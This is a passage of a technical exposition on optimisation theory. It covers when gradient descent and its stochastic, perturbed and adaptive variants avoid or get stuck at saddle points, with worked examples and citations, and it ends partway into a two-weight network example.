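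A run can also converge to a strict saddle by first landing on its stable set. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, use the function ¼y² − q(y)x², where q is 1 for y up to 10 and −1 for y from 30 upwards. The origin is a strict saddle, with curvature −2 in x and ½ in y. But for y above 30 the curvature in x is 2, so a step with η = ½ sets x to exactly zero. After that, x stays at zero and y shrinks by a quarter at each step, so the run converges to the saddle along the y-axis.

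Both examples depend on an exact match between the rate and the curvature over a whole region. With η = 0.9 on Musat and Boumal's function, a run from (3, 1) goes to (0.3, 0.1). From there y grows by a factor of 1.9 per step, and the run has left the inner disc by the fifth step. Schaeffer and McCalla proved that rates up to 2/L are safe if the points where some curvature equals 1/η have volume zero and include no saddles. This condition is hard to check.

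Musat and Boumal showed that, for almost every constant learning rate η > 0, this condition does not need checking. Their theorem covers any function with continuous second derivatives and does not require bounded curvature.

The derivative of the update at a point θ is I − ηH, which fails to be invertible only when the rate η equals 1/λ for one of the n eigenvalues λ of H. Each point therefore has at most n bad rates, so the bad pairs of a point and a rate have volume zero in the space of all such pairs. It follows that for almost every rate, the points where the derivative is not invertible have volume zero. For those rates, a theorem that Ponomarev published in 1987 guarantees that the update never maps a set of positive volume to one of volume zero. Musat and Boumal also replaced the usual stable manifold theorem with a 1977 version that does not need an invertible derivative at the saddle.

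Because the theorem covers only "almost every" rate, a particular round number can still be a bad rate for a particular loss, as η = 1 is above. No rate below 1/L is bad. The result for large rates is also weaker than it looks, because a large rate makes minima unstable too. On ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², the minima have curvature 2 in the y-direction, so the multiplier there is below −1 when η is above 1. Almost no run then converges to either the saddle or a minimum.

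*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, again for almost every learning rate, the update never maps a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers with common activations, including ReLU. The proof uses this property to trace the surface W back to distant starting points. The stable manifold theorem still requires the update to be differentiable near the saddle, which it may not be for a ReLU network because the loss has kinks.

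Practical training rarely keeps the learning rate constant. Musat and Boumal cite a proof that the theorem also holds for schedules fixed in advance whose rates fall no faster than 1/t. If the rates fall too fast, a run can stop before it reaches a critical point. For example, if η starts at ¼ on x² − y² and halves at every step, a run from (1, 0.001) stalls near (0.29, 0.0024).

Methods that choose the learning rate during the run are harder to analyse. A backtracking line search starts each step from a large trial rate and reduces it by a fixed factor until the loss falls by enough. Two neighbouring points can then receive different rates, which makes the update discontinuous, so the stable manifold theorem doesn't apply. Musat and Boumal start the search from the last accepted rate instead of the original one when the gradient norm is below a threshold. Close to a saddle the rate can then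 only fall, and because the curvature there is bounded, it falls only finitely many times. From some step on, the method is ordinary gradient descent at a constant rate, and for almost every initial trial rate it avoids strict saddles. There is still no proof for the unmodified search, which is the common one.

### Functions without second derivatives

The theorem requires continuous second derivatives and can fail without them, even if the function curves downward in some direction from the critical point. Davis and Drusvyatskiy consider the function (|x| + |y|)² − 2x², which equals −x² along the x-axis and so decreases quadratically from the origin. Yet gradient flow converges to the origin from a cone of starting points around the y-axis.

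To find the cone's width, consider the quadrant where x and y are both positive. There the function is y² + 2xy − x², and the flow obeys dx/dt = 2x − 2y and dy/dt = −2x − 2y. From any starting point with y > (1 + √2)x, x reaches zero while y is still positive. The function rises on both sides of the y-axis, so the flow then stays on the axis and moves down to the origin. The other quadrants mirror this one, so the starting points that lead to the origin fill two 45-degree cones, a quarter of all directions.

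Davis and Drusvyatskiy smoothed out the kinks, giving the function a continuous gradient everywhere while keeping the same quadratic decrease, but descent still converged to the origin from a set of positive volume. The smoothed function has no Hessian at the origin, so the matrix I − ηH that the proof starts from doesn't exist there.

This behaviour, like that of x³, disappears when almost any small linear term is added to the function. Some kinks are also harmless. The function |x| − y² has a kink along the y-axis, but descent reaches the origin only from starting points on the x-axis. The difference is that this kink follows a smooth curve, and the function is smooth along the curve and rises steeply on either side. Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that some standard methods for non-smooth problems avoid saddles with this structure from almost every starting point.

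Their proof covers weakly convex functions, those that become convex after the addition of a large enough multiple of x² + y². Such functions can have upward kinks like that of |x| but not downward ones. ReLU networks produce downward kinks even with a single weight w. For a target of 1, the squared error (1 − max(0, w))² is flat for negative w and has slope −2 just to the right of zero.

### Whether the run converges at all

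The theorem restricts only where a run can converge. As Lee and colleagues remark, it is trivially true of a run that has no limit. It also does not exclude a run that repeatedly returns to the neighbourhood of a saddle without converging there.

Even gradient flow on a smooth loss can circle forever, as it does on the "Mexican hat" functions. Curry described a surface of this kind in 1944, with a gully that winds infinitely often around a circle, and Mahony (2004), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, gives an explicit example. In polar coordinates, with radius r and angle φ, its value for r < 1 is

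f = e^(−s) · [1 − A·sin(φ − s)], where s = 1/(1 − r²) and A = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴)

and its value for r ≥ 1 is zero. The function has derivatives of every order everywhere, including on the circle r = 1.

One solution of gradient flow on this function is the spiral φ = 1/(1 − r²). As r approaches 1, the angle grows without limit. After one full turn r is 0.917, and after two turns it is 0.959. Along the spiral the sine is zero, so the loss is e^(−φ), and each lap divides it by about 535. Each lap also takes about 535 times as long as the one before, so the run would soon appear to have stopped. The points on the circle r = 1 are global minima, so the loss goes to zero, but the parameters never converge.

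Classical theory doesn't exclude this, since it guarantees only that the gradient norm tends to zero, as it does here. Isolated critical points together with bounded level sets would be enough to force convergence, but here the critical points form a continuum. A more widely useful condition is the Łojasiewicz inequality. Near a critical point θ* it requires

‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ c·|f(θ) − f(θ*)|^μ

for some c > 0 and some μ between 0 and 1. This prevents the slope from being too small for the height that remains.

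The inequality forces convergence because it limits how far gradient flow can travel. Gradient flow moves at speed ‖∇f‖ and lowers the loss at rate ‖∇f‖², so the loss falls by ‖∇f‖ per unit of distance. If f(θ*) = 0, this is at least c·f^μ, and the remaining distance is at most f^(1−μ)/(c(1 − μ)). This bound is finite, and a path of finite length has an end point. For x⁴ the slope is 4|x|³, so the inequality holds with μ = ¾ and c = 4, and the bound is exactly |x|, the distance to the minimum. On the Mexican hat's spiral, the slope near the circle is approximately f. That corresponds to μ = 1, the first value the inequality excludes, and the bound becomes infinite.

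Every analytic function satisfies the inequality near its critical points. *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions* (Absil, Mahony and Andrews, 2005) extends the argument from gradient flow to step-by-step methods. Each step must lower the loss by at least a fixed fraction of the gradient norm times the step's length, and the method must never move without lowering the loss. On an analytic function, the run then either goes to infinity or converges to a single point. Descent with η below 2/L meets both conditions, with 1 − ηL/2 as the fraction. The result does not require convexity or isolated critical points.

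The exponent μ also limits how slowly a run can converge to a minimum. Lee and colleagues show that the distance to the minimum shrinks at least geometrically when μ is at most ½, and at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of steps k when μ is larger. For x⁴, this bound is proportional to 1/√k.

Musat and Boumal combine convergence and saddle avoidance in a theorem for their modified line search. If the loss is analytic, then for almost every initial trial rate and almost every starting point, the run either leaves every bounded region or converges to a second-order stationary point. Going to infinity is not always a failure, since descent on e^(−x) increases x forever while the loss tends to zero. A second-order stationary point, however, can still be a degenerate saddle.

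### Random gradients

Stochastic gradient descent adds a random error Z to every gradient, so the method no longer applies one fixed map. These errors can push a run off a saddle. In a direction with curvature −a, each step turns the displacement v into (1 + ηa)v − ηZ, and later steps amplify each error by the same factor 1 + ηa. For v to tend to zero, the starting displacement would have to equal the sum of all the future errors, each multiplied by its learning rate and divided by the growth up to that point. If the errors vary in this direction, this has probability zero. Even a run that begins exactly on the saddle then leaves it, so the start need not be random.

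Pemantle (1990), in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, proved this for random processes whose nth step has size of order 1/n, provided the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional". His result requires that the Hessian have no zero eigenvalues at the saddle, which excludes lines of saddles. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, removed that restriction, allowing whole surfaces of strict saddles as long as the non-zero eigenvalues stay bounded away from zero along them. With learning rates proportional to 1/nᵖ, where 0 < p ≤ 1, the probability of converging to such a surface is zero from every starting point.

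The learning rate has to fall because gradient descent with a constant rate and persistent noise does not converge. On ½x² with η = 0.1 and gradient errors of standard deviation 1, x keeps fluctuating around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also assume that the errors are bounded and average to zero, and that the slope of the loss is bounded, a condition that even a quadratic loss violates. Their main condition on the noise, which makes Pemantle's phrase precise, is that there is a constant c > 0 such that, at every point and for every direction u of length 1, the average of the positive part of Z·u is at least c. This means that the noise pushes in every direction by at least some minimum amount on average, though not necessarily equally.

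Noise in training usually comes from the random choice of examples, and this noise often fails the condition. With 1,000 examples and a million parameters, the differences between the examples' gradients span at most 999 dimensions, so the noise is zero in at least 999,001 independent directions. The noise can also be zero in every direction at the saddle itself. For example, a network with output a·b·x, where a and b are its weights, has a saddle at a = b = 0 if inputs and targets are correlated. The gradient of every example is zero there, so no choice of examples can move a run off that point.

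Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove avoidance without the condition in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*. Their results cover stochastic gradient descent and random reshuffling, which goes through all the examples in a new random order on each pass, as most training programs do. They could not use the usual proof because a saddle of the average loss is generally not a fixed point of the update computed from one batch.

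When the loss has kinks, even noise in all directions may not be enough to prevent convergence to a repelling point. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points* (2026) constructs a two-dimensional example in which the run converges to such a point with probability one, despite noise drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 1/200. Unlike in Davis and Drusvyatskiy's example, the failure persists under every sufficiently small tilt of the function. It depends on the noise being bounded, since the paper also proves avoidance for Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

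At each step, randomised coordinate descent picks one parameter at random and moves only that one, by −η times its partial derivative. All the partial derivatives are zero at a critical point, so the random picks can't move a run off a saddle, and avoidance has to come from a random start. Chen, Li and Li (2025) proved in *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points* that the combinations of a starting point and a sequence of picks that lead to a strict saddle have measure zero. They assume that η is below 1/L and that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any strict saddle and varies regularly near each one. If all critical points are also isolated and the level sets are bounded, the method converges to a second-order stationary point with probability one.

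The function xy shows how this can work even though neither coordinate has any curvature of its own. Picking x changes it to x − ηy, and picking y changes it to y − ηx. Once x and y have opposite signs, every step makes one of them larger in absolute value. For a run to reach the saddle, x and y would have to keep the same sign forever. For almost every sequence of picks, the starting points for which this happens form a single line through the origin, whose slope depends on the sequence. Chen and colleagues use a random version of the stable manifold theorem, in which the surface W also depends on the picks.

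## How long escape takes and what noise changes

The avoidance theorem sets no limit on how many steps a run can spend near a strict saddle before it leaves. For a single saddle, the multipliers give the number. Suppose a run starts at distance δ from the saddle along a downward direction with eigenvalue λ. Each descent step multiplies that distance by 1 + η|λ|, so the distance reaches 1 after

t = log(1/δ) / log(1 + η|λ|)

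steps, rounded up. This is the escape time from a neighbourhood of radius 1. On x² − y² with η = 1/4 the distance grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so a run that starts 10⁻⁶ from the x-axis needs 35 steps and one that starts 10⁻¹² away needs 69. Starting a million times closer costs only 34 more steps. Very close starts are also rare. If y starts at a uniformly random value between −1 and 1, it lands within 10⁻⁶ of the axis once in a million runs, and the average escape takes three steps.

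Weak curvature delays escape more than starting close to the saddle does. When η|λ| is small, the escape time is approximately log(1/δ)/(η|λ|), so a curvature ten times weaker makes it ten times longer. With η|λ| = 0.001, a run that starts at δ = 10⁻⁶ needs about 13,800 steps. At a degenerate saddle, the escape time no longer grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. Gradient flow on x³ takes a time of about 1/(3δ) to get from −δ to −1, which is roughly 333,000 for δ = 10⁻⁶. At a strict saddle with curvature −1, the flow covers the same distance in 13.8.

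Whether δ is small in practice depends on what the run did before it reached the saddle. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-dimensional example that joins x² − y² to a long slope, −4x + y², on the left. With η = 1/4, each step on the slope moves x forward by 1 and halves y. A run that starts R steps up the slope arrives with y multiplied by about 2⁻ᴿ and needs about 1.7R steps to leave the saddle. Du and colleagues consider this case unnatural, because an exponentially long escape would need an exponentially distant start. But the same shrinking can happen at an earlier saddle, where it compounds.

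### A function on which descent takes exponential time

The construction uses two constants L > γ > 0. Here L is a coefficient of the function, whose largest curvature is 2L. In two dimensions the function has three pieces:

- −γx² + Ly² near a first saddle at (0, 0), which the run leaves along x
- L(x − 2)² − γy² near a second saddle at (2, 0), which the run leaves along y
- L(x − 2)² + L(y − 2)² near the minimum at (2, 2)

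As the run leaves the first saddle, x grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηγ per step, while y, which must grow at the second saddle, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηL. If the run leaves the first saddle after t₁ steps, y has shrunk by a factor of (1 − 2ηL)^t₁, and undoing this takes at least (L/γ)t₁ further steps. The run therefore leaves the second saddle no earlier than step t₁(L + γ)/γ. The factor (L + γ)/γ does not depend on the learning rate η, so a smaller rate does not remove the delay.

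With more dimensions, the function can have more saddles in a row, and each departure time is at least (L + γ)/γ times the one before. Du and colleagues use L = e and γ = 1, so the factor is 3.7. The table shows gradient descent on the simplified function in five dimensions, with η = 1/(4L) and every coordinate starting at 0.5. At this step size, each waiting coordinate halves at every step, and undoing one halving takes 4.1 steps.

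| Saddle | Escape coordinate on arrival | Steps spent there | Step of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 128 | 158 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 653 | 811 |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴⁵ | 3,334 | 4,145 |

The departure times grow by a factor of at least 5.1 per saddle. The guaranteed factor is lower, at 3.7, because the guarantee also covers very small learning rates. Even at 3.7, escaping a hundred saddles would take more than 10⁵⁶ steps.

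Because the pieces of the simplified function do not join up, Du and colleagues put buffer regions between them, filled with polynomials of degree at most five. They reflected the result across every axis so that starts with negative coordinates follow the same kind of route, then extended the function to the whole space. The final function has 2ᵈ minima in d dimensions. If the start is drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, then with probability one descent stays a constant distance away from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. A similar result holds for normally distributed starts. The avoidance theorem still applies, since the run eventually leaves every saddle.

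Du and colleagues compared plain descent with a version that adds small random displacements, in simulations with d = 5 and d = 10. The loss of plain descent fell in steps, with a flat stretch at each saddle. Each stretch was longer than the previous one by a fixed factor, which increased with L/γ. With random displacements, the stretches stayed about the same length, and this version finished first in every experiment.

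Du and colleagues designed their function to be slow, and the delay compounds only because every waiting coordinate curves upward at every earlier saddle. The sum of ¼yᵢ⁴ − ½yᵢ² over d coordinates also has 2ᵈ minima, among 3ᵈ critical points, but all its coordinates grow at the same time, so the typical time to get near a minimum increases only like log d. Du and colleagues note that functions with special structure may behave well, and they cite a proof that descent stays away from all saddle points when it computes the square root of a matrix. The minima in their construction also lie outside the region where runs start. They expect that descent can be this slow even when a minimum lies inside that region, but this is an open question.

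The construction also works in two dimensions. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) arranges the saddles as a staircase, so that the run leaves them alternately along x and along y. Each stay lasts about L/γ times as long as the previous one. In simulations with nine saddles, plain descent eventually stopped permanently, because the coordinate along which it had to escape was so close to the saddle's that the computer rounded the difference to zero. Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so if the distance from a saddle there grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, the run either leaves within about 90 steps or never leaves. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 added at each step, the run escaped and reached the minimum. Zuo's function does not have second derivatives everywhere, so the avoidance theorem does not cover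 it.

### Perturbed gradient descent

If escape is slow because a coordinate has become too small, a random displacement can make it larger again. In the five-dimensional example, resetting each waiting coordinate to 0.01 would shorten every long stay to 28 steps. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) describes perturbed gradient descent, which adds a small random displacement whenever the gradient is small.

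The method needs two constants of the loss. The first, ℓ, bounds the curvature, as L does in the avoidance theorem. The second, ρ, bounds how fast the Hessian changes from place to place: over a distance s, no curvature changes by more than ρs. The user also chooses an accuracy ε and an acceptable probability of failure p. From these the method computes a learning rate of about 1/ℓ, a kick radius r, a gradient threshold, a waiting time and a minimum decrease in loss. It then repeats three instructions:

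1. If the gradient norm is below the threshold and the last kick is longer ago than the waiting time, save the current point. Then move to a uniformly random point in the ball of radius r around it.
2. If exactly one waiting time has passed since the last kick and the loss has fallen by less than the minimum decrease, stop and return the saved point.
3. Otherwise, take an ordinary descent step.

The first instruction adds a kick only where the gradient is small, so most of the run is plain descent. It allows at most one kick per waiting time, which gives a small displacement time to grow. The second instruction tests for a saddle without computing second derivatives. If a kick followed by descent does not lower the loss, the point saved before the kick probably has no strong downward curvature.

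The waiting time that Jin and colleagues use follows from the escape-time formula, apart from constants and a logarithm. The method tests for curvatures below −√(ρε), and with η = 1/ℓ the escape time from such a curvature is about log(1/δ) · ℓ/√(ρε).

They then had to show that a random kick rarely lands at a point from which the run stays near the saddle for the whole waiting time. On a quadratic with one downward direction, these points fill a flat disc, and on a general loss the disc bends into what Jin and colleagues call a "thin pancake". They bound its thickness by comparing two runs whose starting points differ only along the steepest downward direction. A run that barely lowers the loss cannot travel far, because every descent step lowers the loss by at least half of η times the squared gradient norm. Two stuck runs would therefore both stay near the saddle, but the gap between them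 grows exponentially, so at least one must leave. This means the pancake is at most about pr/√d thick in d dimensions.

The √d is needed because a random point in a high-dimensional ball of radius r usually lies only about r/√d from the centre along any given direction. In a million dimensions, a kick moves the run along the escape direction by about a thousandth of the kick's length. Escape time depends on the logarithm of this distance, so this adds only about 17 steps if the distance grows by a factor of 1.5 per step.

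### What the bound guarantees

Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the method stops at an approximate second-order stationary point after a number of steps of order

ℓ(f(θ₀) − f*)/ε² · log⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²p))

where f* is the lowest value of the loss and Δ is any upper bound on f(θ₀) − f*. Without the logarithm, this is the classical number of steps that plain descent needs to find a point with gradient norm at most ε. The two agree because both kinds of progress are equally fast. A step with gradient norm above ε lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2ℓ). A successful kick lowers it by about √(ε³/ρ) over about ℓ/√(ρε) steps, which averages ε²/ℓ per step. The loss can fall by at most f(θ₀) − f* in total, and this limits the number of steps of either kind.

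The bound grows slowly with dimension, but its logarithmic factor can still be large. With a million parameters, ε = p = 0.01 and the other constants equal to 1, the logarithm is about 28 and its fourth power is about 580,000. The formula is an upper bound on the worst case, so it does not predict how long a particular run will take. An earlier analysis of noisy descent gave a bound that grew at least as fast as d⁴, which is 10²⁴ for a million parameters.

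Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, simplified the method by adding Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step, with no thresholds. The bound again grows like 1/ε² up to logarithms, but it guarantees only that the run visits an approximate second-order stationary point at least once, and the run may then leave it. If the run continues for twice as many steps, about half of the points it visits qualify, so a point chosen at random has a good chance of qualifying. With gradients estimated from random examples, the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁴ if each example's gradient varies smoothly with the parameters, and like d/ε⁴ otherwise.

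Acceleration reduces the number of steps further. Guo, Han and colleagues (2020) report in *Escaping Saddle Points Efficiently with Occupation-Time-Adapted Perturbations* that a perturbed method with momentum needs about 1/ε^(7/4) steps, again up to logarithmic factors. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) replaces the fixed bound on the curvature with one that can grow with the loss.

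An approximate second-order stationary point can have a gradient norm of up to ε and curvatures down to −√(ρε), so it can be a strict saddle with weak downward curvature. For example, the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − 0.05y² has a strict saddle at the origin, with curvature −0.1 in y, and minima near y = ±0.32. Between the minima ρ is about 1.9, so with ε = 0.01 the curvature limit is −0.14 and the saddle qualifies. The loss at the saddle is only 0.0025 above the minimum, so stopping there does little harm. With ε = 0.001 the limit is −0.044, which excludes the saddle.

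A degenerate saddle counts as an approximate second-order stationary point however small ε is. Kicks sometimes help there too, although the theorem does not guarantee it. On x³, a kick that moves the run left past zero lets it continue downhill. Guo and colleagues point out that a uniform kick goes the wrong way half the time. For each coordinate, their method tracks which side of the current point the run has spent more time on and favours kicks to the other side. They prove that it finds approximate second-order stationary points at least as fast as the original method, and in their experiments it also escaped faster.

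For some losses, every approximate second-order stationary point is close to a minimum once ε is small enough. Jin and colleagues require every point to have a large gradient, a direction of strongly negative curvature or a local minimum nearby. Their 2019 paper gives the example of finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix M by fitting xxᵀ to it. If M is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the loss ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖² has minima at (±√2, 0), saddles at (0, ±1) with curvatures −1 and 2, and a maximum at the origin. Every critical point other than the minima has a direction of curvature −1 or less. Both minima give the same product xxᵀ, so they are equally good, and a method that escapes strict saddles solves the problem. This argument does not extend to neural networks in general, because their losses may not meet the condition and nobody knows their constants ℓ and ρ.

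### When noise pulls a run into a saddle

Perturbed gradient descent adds its own noise in every direction. For a run that starts exactly on a saddle, with η = 0.01, curvature −1 and gradient errors of standard deviation 1, the accumulated errors have the same effect as a starting displacement of about 0.07. A typical escape then takes about 270 steps.

How quickly noise moves a run away from a critical point also depends on how flat the point is. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes stochastic gradient descent in one dimension, with noise that is equally strong everywhere. It shows that a run can stay near a maximum for a long time, and that the time depends on how many derivatives of the loss are zero there. If the loss forms a sharp peak, with straight slopes on both sides, the run does not stay.

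The randomness in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples, not from added noise. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call a saddle Type-I if this randomness persists there and Type-II if it vanishes in every direction that does not curve upward. Near a Type-II saddle, each batch multiplies the displacement in those directions by its own random factor, because the gradient at the saddle is zero for every batch but the curvature varies from batch to batch.

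Suppose that in the y-direction half of the examples have curvature −1 and the other half 0.7, and that each step uses one random example. The average curvature is −0.15, so the average loss curves downward. With η = 1, each step multiplies y by 2 or by 0.3 with equal probability. Descent on the average loss multiplies y by the mean of these factors, 1.15, so it escapes, growing y from 10⁻⁶ to about 1 in 99 steps. But a long random run contains about equal numbers of both steps, and one of each multiplies y by 0.6. The typical factor per step is therefore the geometric mean, √0.6 ≈ 0.77. After 100 steps a typical run has shrunk y by a factor of about 10¹¹, and y converges to zero with probability one.

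The average of y over many runs nevertheless grows by 15% per step, to more than a million times its starting value after 100 steps, because a few runs have unusually many doublings. A run needs at least 64 doublings in 100 steps to end further from the saddle than it started, which happens in about 0.3% of runs. An analysis based on the average distance would therefore predict escape, although almost no run escapes.

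Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum, and the sign of the average logarithm decides the outcome. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the displacement in one direction tends to zero exactly when

E[log|1 − ηh|] < 0

where h is the curvature of a random batch and E is the average over batches. This average logarithm is the Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure in the theory of dynamical systems of how fast nearby paths separate. The same quantity governs stochastic gradient descent at minima: a theorem in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) makes its sign the test of whether a global minimum of a suitable kind is stable.

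In the example, the saddle attracts runs when the learning rate η is between 0.43 and 1.92. Below 0.43, the product of the two factors exceeds 1 and runs escape. Above 1.92, the steps are so long that runs overshoot and move away. The result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues requires a falling learning rate as well as noise in every direction. A falling rate eventually drops below 0.43, so the trap does not contradict their result.

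Larger batches also remove the trap, because averaging brings the factors closer to 1.15. At η = 1, batches of two random examples still lead to the saddle, but batches of three lead away from it. Noise slows escape even when the learning rate is low enough to allow it. Among rates below 0.43, typical escape is fastest at η = 0.21, where it takes about 870 steps from 10⁻⁶, about twice as many as descent on the average loss at the same rate.

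An earlier paper by Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, makes both points with simpler distributions. In one example, each step has a one-half chance of landing exactly on a maximum, so after t steps only a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of runs are still moving. In another, escape can be arbitrarily slow even at the best learning rate. If the two curvatures are 1 and −1.1, the best learning rate up to 1 is about 0.045, and escape from a distance of 10⁻⁶ takes about 12,000 steps. Descent on the average loss with η = 1 would take 284 steps. The paper also constructs a case in which AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, converges to a maximum.

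### Stochastic collapse in neural networks

These examples have only one or two parameters, and they don't show whether training meets such saddles in practice. Networks do have places where the noise vanishes. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies invariant sets, which stochastic gradient descent never leaves once it is inside, whatever the batches. One kind contains the networks in which all the weights into and out of some neuron are zero, provided the activation function is zero at zero. Another contains the networks in which two neurons in the same layer have identical weights. Every batch then gives both neurons the same gradient, so they stay identical. A smaller network could compute the same function as any network in either set.

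Such a set can attract nearby runs even where the average loss curves downward away from it. In a continuous-time approximation, Chen, Kunin and colleagues find that a one-dimensional invariant point attracts when

f″ > −½D″

Here f″ is the curvature of the average loss and D measures the variance of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. For the saddle with curvatures −1 and 0.7, the condition predicts attraction above η = 0.42, close to the exact threshold of 0.43. It also explains a sharp transition on the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at ±√μ and a maximum at 0. If the noise has size ζ|θ|, runs spread around the minima when ζ² is below 2μ and all collapse to the maximum when ζ² is above 2μ.

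To look for the effect, Chen, Kunin and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and compared the weights of neurons within each layer. After training, many neurons had formed large clusters with almost identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. The theory depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio, but changing the batch size had no such simple effect. The results therefore fit the theory only in part, and the clusters do not show that the average loss curved downward where the neurons merged.

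Ziyin and colleagues tested the trap more directly by fitting a network with one hidden neuron and two weights to 100 noisy data points. The loss has two minima, with largest curvatures of 7.7 and 3.0, and a saddle where both weights are zero. As they raised the learning rate, runs that started at either minimum moved to the saddle, and at still higher rates they diverged. The Lyapunov exponent predicted the learning rate at which runs moved to the saddle. A criterion based on average squared distance instead predicted that runs would move from the sharper minimum to the flatter one.

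Ziyin and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on small photographs, with some of the labels replaced by random ones. They mapped how many of the weights in its largest layers stayed away from zero at different noise levels and learning rates, and the maps resembled those of the simple models. They also suggest that the trap explains why transformers, the networks behind most language models, need a warm-up period with low learning rates. Most networks start with small weights, close to the point where all weights are zero, and if this point is a saddle, it is of Type-II. A high learning rate could then keep the network there, though they did not test this on transformers.

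A run that ends near such a saddle has a higher training loss than it could have reached, but it can still predict new data well. In the example with two minima, the saddle gave better predictions on new data than the flatter minimum. Chen, Kunin and colleagues analyse a two-layer network without activation functions that learns from noisy data. Training noise keeps the network from learning the weaker patterns, many of which come from errors in the data. When the learning rate later drops, the saddle starts to repel, and the network learns the stronger patterns first. In their image classifiers, training longer at a learning rate of 0.1 before dropping it to 0.01 gave fewer independent neurons and higher test accuracy, even though accuracy had already levelled off before the drop.

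### Adam and Muon near saddles

Most large networks are trained with methods that rescale the gradient, which changes the escape time. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If the averages covered only the latest step, every parameter would move by exactly η, however small its gradient. On x² − y² with η = 0.01, this version of Adam would take y from 10⁻⁶ past 1 in 100 steps, while gradient descent needs 698. Adam's usual settings average squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, so large gradients from before the saddle keep its steps short for some time after it reaches the saddle.

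Adam can still stall at a saddle. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) examines a loss for reconstructing one image, computed from all the data at once so that there is no gradient noise. Adam made early progress and then reached a saddle. L-BFGS, a low-memory version of BFGS, never left the saddle where it began. SOAP, which rescales the gradient along directions it estimates during training, reached 77.65 decibels of reconstruction quality in a million steps, against 78.2 for Adam. The paper concludes that rescaling removes the delay from unequal curvatures but does not get past the saddle. The L-BFGS result is harder to interpret, because a fixed positive definite preconditioner cannot make a saddle attract nearby iterates. The run may only have been too slow to leave in the steps allowed.

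Muon, a newer method, rescales the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Muon replaces all the singular values of the gradient with 1, so each step moves the weights equally far in each of these directions. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026) studies the effect when two weight matrices, both starting near zero, are trained so that their product matches a given target matrix.

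Near zero, gradient descent multiplies the weights for each pattern in the target by about 1 + ηs per step, where s is the pattern's strength. With η = 0.01, weights that already point in the right direction take about 1,160 steps to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 if s = 1, and about 11,500 if s = 0.1. Muon adds η to the weights for both patterns at each step, so both reach 0.1 in 10 steps. Its escape time therefore hardly depends on how close to the saddle the run started or how weakly the loss curves downward. Muon and gradient descent still end in similar places. With smaller starting weights, both reach solutions in which the two matrices are closer in size.

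## Where saddle points in neural networks come from

A network multiplies the weights of successive layers together, and the units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. Each property creates saddle points in the loss for almost any training data. Researchers have also argued that saddles must vastly outnumber minima in any loss with enough parameters, but the evidence for this is weaker.

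### Two weights in series

The smallest network with a saddle has two weights. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, so for an input of 1 its output is w₁w₂. If the target is 1, the loss is

f(w₁, w₂) = ½(1 − w₁w₂)²

The error is r = 1 − w₁w₂, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to w₁ and w₂ are −r·w₂ and −r·w₁. Both are zero where r = 0, and these global minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Both are also zero at the origin, because each has the other weight as a factor. When one weight is zero, changing the other has no effect on the output.

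At the origin the Hessian has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalues −1 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Raising both weights makes their product positive and lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions makes the product negative and raises the loss.

A descent step adds ηr·w₂ to w₁ and ηr·w₁ to w₂. The sum p = w₁ + w₂ and the difference q = w₁ − w₂ therefore follow separate rules:

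p ← (1 + ηr)p and q ← (1 − ηr)q

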